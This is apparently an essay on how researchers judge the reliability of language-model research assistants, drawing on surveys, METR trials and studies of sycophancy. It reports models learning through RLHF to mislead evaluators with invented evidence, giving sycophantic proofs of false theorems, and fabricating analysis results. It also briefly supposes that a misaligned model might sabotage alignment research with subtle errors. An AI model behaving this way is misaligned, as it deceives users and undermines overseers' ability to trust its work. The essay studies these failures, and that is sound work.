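# Language models as research assistants: how people judge their reliability and where the judgement misleads

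## What is claimed and what would test it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to whatever a user types. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Researchers use them to propose ideas, find literature, derive results, calculate, check drafts and advise on what to try next. Here, "research assistant" means a model in any of these roles. The practice is common. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports, based on the company's own logs, that nearly 1.3 million people a week discussed advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT in January 2026. In a survey of more than 600 scientists for Google, nearly half reported using some form of AI every day (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*, 2026).

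Many of these users say that the models give good ideas and sound advice. Usually they are reporting an impression, which is a judgement of reliability formed from use, without a fixed sample or a count of errors. Reliability is the share of a model's outputs on a stated kind of task that are right, counting all outputs, even those the user threw away or forgot. Measuring it requires a systematic check, with tasks fixed in advance, every attempt counted, and answers graded by a standard that does not depend on whether the user liked them.

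The difference hardly matters when a user asks for a short program, because they can run it to see whether it works. It matters a great deal in an open-ended domain, such as choosing a research question or following a long argument in theoretical physics, where no quick test shows whether an idea is right or worth pursuing.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Language models are good at research" can mean that a model can do some research task. One verified success is enough to show this, no matter how many failures came before it. It can also mean that a model does the task reliably. This is a claim about the proportion of attempts that succeed, so a success story is very little evidence for it unless we know how many attempts were made. Or it can mean that users can tell when the model has failed. This depends on the users as much as on the model, and it can be false even when the model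 is very good.

A false acceptance is a wrong output that the user takes to be right. The number of false acceptances depends on the user's checking as well as on the model. Suppose a model writes a correct script one time in five, and the user runs every script on a case with a known answer. The model is a nuisance but does no harm. Now suppose a model writes a correct proof nineteen times in twenty, and none of its users can tell which proof is wrong. They will build on the wrong proofs along with the correct ones.

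By late 2026, models had solved open problems in mathematics that many experts had thought were beyond them, so the claim about ability is no longer in serious doubt. The other two claims are still open, and people may wrongly treat such successes as evidence for them.

### How an impression forms

*The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a feature in *Science*, describes a spring visit to the Center for Astrophysics | Harvard & Smithsonian, where stories of miraculous progress with language models had begun to spread. One came from Alyssa Goodman, who wanted to know how the spiral arms of a distant galaxy move. For years her group had failed to separate that motion from patterns in the data caused by the spin and geometry of our own Galaxy. ChatGPT solved the problem in a few minutes. Her group was planning several papers on the resulting data set, which she called the best map of its kind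 by a factor of about 100.

Goodman knows this problem as well as anyone, and her judgement deserves weight, but it is only one problem, and people heard about it because it went well. More than 600 people work at the center. Sokol doesn't report how many other problems they gave a model that season or what the results were, and probably nobody kept a record.

Cecilia Garraffo, who heads the center's AstroAI group, had a different experience. She asked the best publicly available versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of spacetime around a rotating black hole in Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity, an alternative to general relativity. The problem was very hard but well posed, and she was optimistic. After some back-and-forth in which Claude's replies indicated that an interesting result was coming, it produced an entire paper. The paper looked impressive, and a colleague who only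 skimmed it would have passed it on as another success. When Garraffo read it, she realised that it restated existing ideas in a convoluted way. She told Sokol that the models had failed "miserably".

The speed and completeness of a model's output are obvious at once, but its errors can take weeks to find. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc at the same center, used Claude to write a general relativity textbook, with sample problems and figures, in about two hours. When Sokol met him, he was still checking it for errors but already believed that "these tools are about to take over". He may be right, but he did not yet know how many errors the book contained.

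Two people can also watch the same outputs and leave with opposite impressions. In September 2025 a guest speaker in New York University's physics department ran a system called Denario in the background while he talked. A group at the Flatiron Institute built Denario, which is a harness, meaning software that calls a model many times, for example to draft, criticise and revise an answer. Whole papers appeared on the screen behind him, some goofy and some plausible, and he told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needs graduate students any more. Matthew Daunt, a seventh-year student in the room, thought that even the most impressive papers did not look very useful as science. Nobody graded the papers, so the disagreement was not resolved.

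### What the usage figures measure

Much of the large-scale evidence on how scientists use models comes from the companies that sell them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. All three authors work for OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. The programme began as a pilot in July 2026, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it offered the GPT-5.6 models at launch.

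Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Ideas made up a smaller share, but 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. That figure counts anyone who sent at least three such messages. In about 36% of the messages about ideas, the scientist asked for improvements to an idea they already had. In about 35% they gave the model a specific question to help with, and in about 23% they asked it to propose the question.

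The follow-up rate is the figure most directly relevant to reliability. Scientists went back to the model for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. The rate was 38% for writing and communication, and 34% both for research software and for the analysis of evidence and theory. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request required more expertise.

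Scientists may check more or less than a third of what they get, because follow-ups are an imperfect measure of checking. A request to shorten a paragraph counts as a follow-up, although it has nothing to do with whether the paragraph is true. And if a scientist runs the code on a laptop or opens the paper the model recommended, the chat doesn't record that check.

Even when a follow-up asks for a check, the check is not systematic. The user decides when to ask, and presumably asks when something looks wrong, so errors that look right go unquestioned. The reply then comes from the same model that made the error. If that model is prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy, its second answer may follow the user's hint. The follow-up rate also does not show whether the first answer was correct. OpenAI's team could not have determined this in the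 study, because they sorted the messages with an automatic classifier and, to protect privacy, did not read them.

The survey that went with the study has a similar limit. Its 251 respondents estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken them about 1.9 times as long without AI, and about 2.8 times as long for research software. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) points out that these are participants' own estimates, with no separate group working without the tools. The participants were also interested enough in AI to join the programme. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whose comments appear in 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), doubts the estimates, arguing that people judge their own productivity badly and that AI enthusiasts judge theirs worse. Liao says in the same article that the data don't show how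 many of the ideas that came from a model ended up in a finished paper.

The respondents knew that the models make mistakes. When asked about difficulties, 45.4% named the time it takes to check and correct outputs, the most common answer. Codreanu and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's survey, whose respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week but also spending substantial time on verification and facing a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Neither survey measured whether users catch the models' mistakes.

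*How scientists use Claude* (2026), an Anthropic study led by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff, raises the possibility that scientists' habits already track reliability fairly well. It covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and a survey of 528 researchers. A Korean forum summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the main figures. Data analysis took up 33.7% of sessions in the ordinary Claude app and 48.1% in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Researchers used Claude much less for generating ideas and gathering data, which they ranked as the most important activities. They used it for tasks in the top fifth on a score of theoretical AI capability two to four times as much as the research time spent on those tasks would predict.

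Scientists may have learned by trial where the model works, and this is probably part of the explanation. But a language model assigned the capability scores, which measure what AI should be able to do with a task, not how often Claude's answers in those sessions were right. A popular belief that models are good at data analysis could raise both the score for that task and how often scientists use Claude for it.

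### Three positions and their dates

People who argue about reliability often have different models in mind, because a claim made in summer 2025 and one made in spring 2026 are about quite different systems.

The companies come closest to the view that models are already dependable colleagues. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (15 January 2026) describes Claude as a "scientific collaborator" and cites Opus 4.5's improvement on benchmarks of figure interpretation, computational biology and protein understanding. OpenAI made a broader statement about GPT-5.2 later that month, writing that the pace of adoption and the quality of the work suggest that science "is entering a new acceleration phase" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner*, 2026).

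Both companies sell the product, and neither promised that it is right most of the time. Adoption is weak evidence of reliability, because people would probably come back to the model whether it was reliable or only seemed so. The benchmarks are better evidence, since they fix the questions and count every answer, but they need questions with known answers, and most research questions don't have them.

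By contrast, in *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2025), the mathematician Aaron Pixton judged language models unhelpful for coming up with proofs, reading papers and learning mathematics directly, after three years of experiments that ended with GPT-5-Thinking. One of the two reasons given for the judgement on proofs was that the models used only standard techniques and never seemed to find an idea that suited the particular problem. Models have since solved open problems, so this no longer holds as a general judgement.

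The other reason has held up better because it concerns how hard the proofs are to check. A human proof usually has a few points where an error is likely, and readers know to look there, but in a model's proof any line may be wrong. Pixton gives an example in which a model split a problem into cases for odd and even whole numbers n. In the even case it wrote in passing that n/2 is odd, so it never considered numbers divisible by 4. This short false statement appeared among true ones and made the problem trivial. Pixton had also seen several mathematicians post model proofs that had impressed them but turned out to be bogus, and suspected that most people are worse at checking such proofs than they think. A stronger model will make fewer of these errors. Whether the remaining ones will be any easier to spot is an empirical question, and one could argue that they should be harder.

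Pixton's note is also a good statement of a third position, that models are dependable only where an expert or a test checks them. Its general principle is that language models are much more useful where the user can easily verify the output. Pixton was happy to have GPT-5-Thinking search the literature. Pixton once described to a model a vector space that ought to exist for any finite connected graph, which would be hard to find by keyword, and the model suggested a few papers that included exactly the right result. But Pixton would not trust the model's summaries of such papers and advised reading the papers instead.

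Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion but was more enthusiastic. In March 2026 he published an account of supervising Claude through a physics paper. According to Sokol, Schwartz watched closely enough to catch many fabrications and bluffs, got a publishable paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, and rated the model at about the level of a second-year graduate student. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, the deputy director of AstroAI, was using Claude that spring to write code and build a model for solar physics. He thought he was in a "sweet spot" because he had learned to program and supervise students before the tools arrived, so he did not have to trust them blindly.

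The third position also makes an assumption, that the expert's check works. Schwartz caught many errors, but a supervisor cannot report how many went unnoticed.

### The share of accepted outputs that are right

A short calculation shows how much depends on the check. Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are right. Let a be the chance that the user accepts an output when it is right, and b the chance that the user accepts one when it is wrong. The user then accepts a share pa + (1 − p)b of everything the model produces, and the share of accepted outputs that are right is

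pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, which here is the user's acceptance of an output. For example, a hard task might have p = 0.2, and a user might have a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. These numbers are invented, but a b of 0.6 is not unreasonable for long arguments that look professional. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 are right and the user accepts 180 of them. The other 800 are wrong and the user accepts 480 of those. The user has accepted 660 outputs, or 66%, and will remember the model as giving good answers about two times in three. Only 180 of the 660 accepted outputs, or 27%, are right.

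Either a better check or a better model would raise the share of accepted outputs that are right. If the model stays the same but the check is much better, at b = 0.1, the user accepts only 80 wrong outputs along with the 180 right ones, and the share rises to 69%. A much better model, at p = 0.7, raises it to 78% even with the original weak check.

| p (outputs that are right) | a (accepts a right one) | b (accepts a wrong one) | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are right |
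|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 66% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 26% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 81% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 66% | 95% |

The users in the top and bottom rows both accept 66% of the outputs they get, so they would describe the model in the same words. But the accepted outputs are right 27% of the time for one user and 95% of the time for the other. Without an outside check, users can observe only how often answers seem good, so they can't tell which of these two situations they are in.

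The same relation is simpler in odds. The odds that an accepted output is right equal the odds before anyone looked, p/(1 − p), times a/b. The user's judgement affects these odds only through a/b. If the user accepts wrong outputs as readily as right ones, a/b is 1 and the judgement adds nothing, even if the user feels expert.

The same scheme also covers trusting a model too little. A sceptic using the better model (p = 0.7) might accept only 30% of the right outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. The sceptic would then accept 24% of all outputs and conclude that the model is poor, even though 64% of the rejected outputs were right.

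The calculation treats p and b as independent, but they may not be. As models improve, the crude mistakes are likely to disappear first, and the ones that remain may be those that most closely resemble correct work. In that case, b would rise with p. If b rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in the third row, the user's check would not help, and 70% of accepted outputs would be right, the same as the model's own rate.

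This matters for AI safety because some plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI models to do much of the alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Such plans depend on people being able to judge the results. Parts of the field have quick tests, but whether a training method will still work on a more capable model than any that exists is a very open-ended question. A false acceptance there could be harmful, since developers might rely on the faulty method when they train the next model. Unlike an honest but fallible assistant, a misaligned model might also deliberately raise b by producing work that is wrong in ways that suit it and are hard to notice.

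### What would count as a test

Each quantity in the formula needs its own kind of evidence. To measure p, someone has to collect all of a model's outputs on a set of tasks and find out which are right. In mathematics, the most reliable method is a formal proof in a language such as Lean, because a computer can check every step. The computer checks only the formal statement it is given, so a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. Where no such proof exists, experts can grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. This keeps them from favouring or marking down work because it came from a machine, but it doesn't correct for anything they overlook. The best test of a research idea is to carry it out, which is slow and expensive, and presumably why so few people do it before forming an opinion.

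Evaluating a model that looks for errors in other people's papers requires two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the model reports. Both are necessary because a useless model that flags every line would still have perfect recall. If a model reported only one real error in a paper with twenty, its precision would be perfect, but it would give its user a false sense of safety.

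The quantities a and b are properties of people, so benchmarks of models can't measure them. To measure them, an experimenter has to show people a mix of outputs already known to be right or wrong and record which ones they accept.

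## Experiments on how people judge a model's help

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran an experiment with 301 adults in the United States. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some judged answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test that runs from high-school to professional level. Others judged trivia answers by GPT-4o-mini. All three models are long out of date. The researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 55%, 50% and 63% of them right, respectively.

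On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this is how often they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgement 100%. Participants scored 59% for GPT-3.5, 60% for PaLM 2 and 59% for GPT-4o-mini. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored 75%, 75% and 78% on the same measure. So these internal probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations conveyed very little of it to participants.

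A further experiment varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at spotting the wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. In the acceptance formula, length raised both a and b.

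Readers responded sensibly when the text expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant that expresses its uncertainty more accurately by keeping only the judgements where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. Participants' estimates then came closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the problem therefore lies in how models write, and developers could fix that part.

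### How training on approval can make errors convincing

Developers shape how models write partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings.

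Training rewards only predicted approval, and a hurried person may approve an incorrect output. If people tend to approve assured, detailed answers, the reward model will learn to score such answers higher. The language model can then raise its score either by being right more often or by being more persuasive when it is wrong. On a task that is hard for the model, persuasion may be easier to learn.

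In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. They used two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people recruited online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and they had three minutes per question. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a hard algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. The researchers did not tell evaluators in either task whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

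After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted (b) and the share of all their verdicts that were wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
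| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the invented hard task from earlier, a fifth of outputs are right and the user accepts 90% of those. If b rose as it did for the programs, the share of accepted outputs that are right would fall from 43% to 32%, even though the model was no worse than before.

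Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on them against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the kind of error had changed. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer might start by arguing for choice A and end by arguing for choice B, which is easy to spot. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked more plausible. One evaluator cited an answer's made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing with it. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators could not easily follow the code and had to rely on the tests. Pixton makes a similar complaint about model proofs, that the errors are no longer in the places readers have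 learned to check.

The programming result is somewhat weaker than it looks. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the data set. They found that this stand-in matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators matched each other, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63. But this reward trains a model to pass easy tests, so it is not very surprising that people who write easy tests were fooled. The reading result with general chatbot preferences is closer to commercial practice and harder to dismiss.

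The researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. This matters for current models because developers now train them heavily on problems that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits such training with the gains in coding and mathematics. Such training is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If so, the effect that Wen and colleagues found should have weakened most in mathematics and code and least in open-ended advice, where a person's approval is often the only training signal available. This is an inference from how the training works,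 and their experiment did not test advice.

### Proofs of false statements

People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training models on people's approval is a likely cause of sycophancy. Mathematics offers an unusually clean way to measure sycophancy, because when researchers ask a model to prove a false statement, any proof it gives must be wrong.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, built a test on this principle from more than 600 problems set in 2025 mathematics competitions. The model GPT-5-mini used each solution to write a false but plausible version of the problem. For instance, a problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then polished the altered statements and threw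 out the silly ones, which left 501. Another member of the team reviewed 100 of these and found two that were too obviously false and one that might be true.

The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and produced a "proof". GPT-5 did this for 28.5% of the statements, Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to grade each answer five times and took the majority grade, which matched the human label for 95% of a sample of 240 answers.

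Of the 501 problems, 318 asked for a proof from the start, and the rest asked for a number or other final answer. GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 38.4% of the proof problems. Its rate was 20.8% when it could solve the original, true version and 47.2% when it couldn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 32.2% and 54.8%. This breakdown is more worrying for a researcher than the averages, because people mostly ask an assistant questions they cannot answer themselves, and at the edge of a field many of those will be too hard for the model as well.

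An experiment by Petrov and colleagues suggests that these figures reflect deference to the user, not just weak mathematics. They asked a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to *disprove* the false statements, and it succeeded in the vast majority of cases. The same model had "proved" 55.5% of them when asked for a proof. It could find the flaws, but mostly did so only when asked to disprove the statements.

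This suggests an easy and worthwhile precaution: opening a new chat and asking the model to refute whatever one hopes is true. But a model that goes along with the request may also "refute" true statements, so the user has to read the refutation as critically as the proof. The researchers also tried instructions against sycophancy and extra training on good examples, each of which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

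Competition problems are not research problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a successor, BrokenArXiv, that takes its false statements from new mathematics papers every month. The first version altered true results from the papers' abstracts. The current version uses only earlier claims that the new paper refutes, such as a conjecture it disproves. This is an improvement because experts had found many of these claims believable, and no one had to invent a plausible falsehood. The model may run calculations and is asked to *attempt* a proof, so it can admit failure without disobeying. A model judge then classifies each answer as a claimed proof, a changed statement, an admission of limits or a rejection of the statement.

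### The same data with different instructions

Data analysis usually has no single right answer to check against, and a user's wishes can influence the result in less obvious ways. Analysts must decide which cases to drop, what to control for and which statistical model to fit, and several choices may be defensible. In one study, 29 teams of human researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

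Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of exercise with AI agents, which are models that write and run their own code over many steps. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each agent received a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and did everything else alone. The three data sets were the football one, American election survey data on television news and political opinions, and data from a trial of AI tools for programmers, which the next part of this section describes.

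The experimenters changed only the role they gave the agent. One version gave neutral instructions, a second described the hypothesis as implausible, and a third described it as plausible. A fourth asked the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis within normal conventions, and a fifth openly encouraged it to hunt for a favourable result. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher in the most eager role than in the most sceptical one on the survey data, and 66 points higher on the programming data.

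Most of that shift came from the instructions to look for support. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. So a user who reveals what they hope to find may not bias the analysis much, at least when the question is as tightly specified as it was here. Repeatedly asking for another specification until the result appears is more like an instruction to look for support, though the user probably would not describe it as asking for a biased analysis.

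Bertran and colleagues also had a model, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the full transcript of every run. It rejected a third of the 4,946 runs, including 23% of the neutral ones and 57% of the most eager ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between roles but did not close it. They used an audit because some agents in pilot runs had confidently reported results they had made up, and others had recited the published finding without analysing the data. Those faults are visible in the transcript, but a user who reads only the final report could easily miss them. The number of faults the auditor missed is unknown, because the researchers thought a full human review of so many analyses was impractical.

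*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a stronger effect of belief alone. In this study, researchers at Stanford gave agents personas with different convictions and set them questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The personas were enough to produce different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. On an immigration data set that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers of different ideologies. A political identity presumably influences an agent much more than a remark that a hypothesis is plausible, which may be why Bertran and colleagues saw so little effect from such remarks.

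Human analysts disagree in the same way, but models let one person run thirty analyses in an afternoon and report only the most favourable. That person could also report all thirty. The Stanford group proposes an "m-value", the probability that a plausible way of doing the analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, and estimates it by having agents try many ways. It is like a p-value, but with the analyst's choices in place of chance in the data. More specific instructions also reduce the spread. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

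### Programmers who felt faster

The programming data came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers worked on mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's summary.

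Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers were experts doing familiar work, with constant feedback from running code, yet on average they got the direction of the effect wrong. The sample was small and the lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the tools may not have slowed them down. The evidence that they overestimated the benefit is much stronger, because a saving of 20% lies far outside the interval.

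The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) reported a second experiment that covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks that both estimates are probably too low. Programmers' confidence in AI had made it hard to test whether that confidence was justified, because it affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150), so the keenest users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said that they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he or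 she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken. METR concluded that programmers were likely faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

The first trial gives reason to be cautious about falling back on asking people how much a model helps them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that drew on a survey of the company's own staff about AI's effect on their work. METR judged the survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The same doubt applies to the time savings that academic scientists reported to OpenAI,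 although the scientists had far better tools than those of early 2025.

METR's other main method tests models directly, without a user. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has now reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. Time horizons have doubled nearly five times since the 2025 trial, so that trial is not proof that current AI is no use to good programmers.

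In the same report, the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results may soon be out of date. For now, the models are weaker at the kind of work where users are least likely to notice the weakness.

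### Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

A model rater can read far more work than any group of people could. If the company uses the same model and instructions each month, the trend is informative even if the percentages themselves are inaccurate. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be hard to explain as noise, and very likely reflects a large change in how people at Anthropic work.

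But the estimate measures who led the work, not whether the work was right or worth doing. A model could confidently lead a project in a poor direction and the share would still go up. Model raters may also share blind spots with the model they rate and favour the same things. The grader in *BrokenMath* was reliable partly because it was given the original theorem and its makers had compared its grades with human labels. Research sessions have no such reference answer. A useful check would be for researchers to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, and then trace what became of the projects that Claude led.

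Anthropic has also tried to test Claude's research judgement more directly. Its essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offers evidence from inside the company. In one experiment, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the results as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It describes the test as picking a better step than the human researcher, but the percentages as how often Claude "matched the human's judgment". Picking a better step is evidence of good judgement, but agreeing with the researcher is evidence of it only when the researcher was right.

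Some outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually wide access to internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the public conclusions. Capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. This is better evidence of useful work than the 26%, because it is based on how good the resulting models are. Specialists in the subject had underestimated how much AI was helping. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected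 a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Counts of output can mislead in the other direction. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a large rise in the amount of code need not speed up research by the same factor, though this is his personal opinion and some colleagues reject it. If a researcher spends half their time coding, even instant coding would only double the pace, unless they also change how they work. Researchers who can produce code more easily may test more ideas but find that about the same share are good.

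### From quizzes and code to research advice

The findings about how people read probably carry over best to researchers. Participants in the confidence experiments could not judge the content, so they relied on length and tone. Researchers are in much the same position outside their own specialty, and help with a neighbouring field is one of the main reasons to use a research assistant. Within their specialty they have more knowledge to judge by, and a discrimination score of 59% surely underestimates their ability. We don't know by how much, because none of these experiments gave experts a mix of right and wrong advice in their own field and as much time as they wanted.

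Time limits are a related difference. The evaluators in the RLHF experiment had three minutes, while a mathematician who cares about a result can spend a week on the proof. But nobody can spend a week on every proof once a model produces several a day. As researchers have more output to check, their working conditions become more like those of the evaluators.

Every statement in *BrokenMath* is false, whereas some of a mathematician's conjectures are true, so the sycophancy rates don't apply directly to research. Suppose that 30 out of 100 conjectures are false and all are too hard for the model. At GPT-5's rate of 47.2%, the mathematician would receive about 14 supposed proofs of false statements. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do much better. The number would still depend on how often the mathematician's conjectures are false, which no test of the model can measure.

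Programmers in METR's trial misjudged how much time they had saved. The trial did not test whether they could recognise bad code, so it provides little evidence about false acceptance. It is directly relevant to claims that a model turned a year's project into two weeks' work, because the person making the claim has to imagine how the project would have gone without the model. A physicist, who usually writes a given paper only once, has less to compare with than a programmer who does many similar tasks.

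Success on well-defined tasks also seems to overstate success on everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with the figures that OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. The extrapolated lengths at an 80% success rate are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios depend a lot on how each party defines a task and a success, and the extrapolations go beyond what METR itself measured. Even if the true gap is a small fraction of that size, a model's score on well-defined tasks would be a poor guide to how it does on messy ones.

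Finally, unlike a quiz answer, research advice can be correct but useless. That was the problem with the AI-designed tests that METR's staff turned down. But the staff relied on their own expert judgement of what is useful, which may be mistaken. One of the rejected designs might have uncovered something important about a model, and the only way to find out is to run it.

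## Amateurs persuaded that they had made discoveries

The volunteers in those experiments spent minutes on each answer and had no stake in it. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, spent about 300 hours in May 2025 discussing a single idea with ChatGPT, and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He later gave reporters the whole transcript, so they could trace how the belief formed. The fullest accounts are DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which reprints a 2025 New York Times investigation, and a magazine feature by Milton (2026), *Man vs. Machine*.

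### Allan Brooks and "chronoarithmics"

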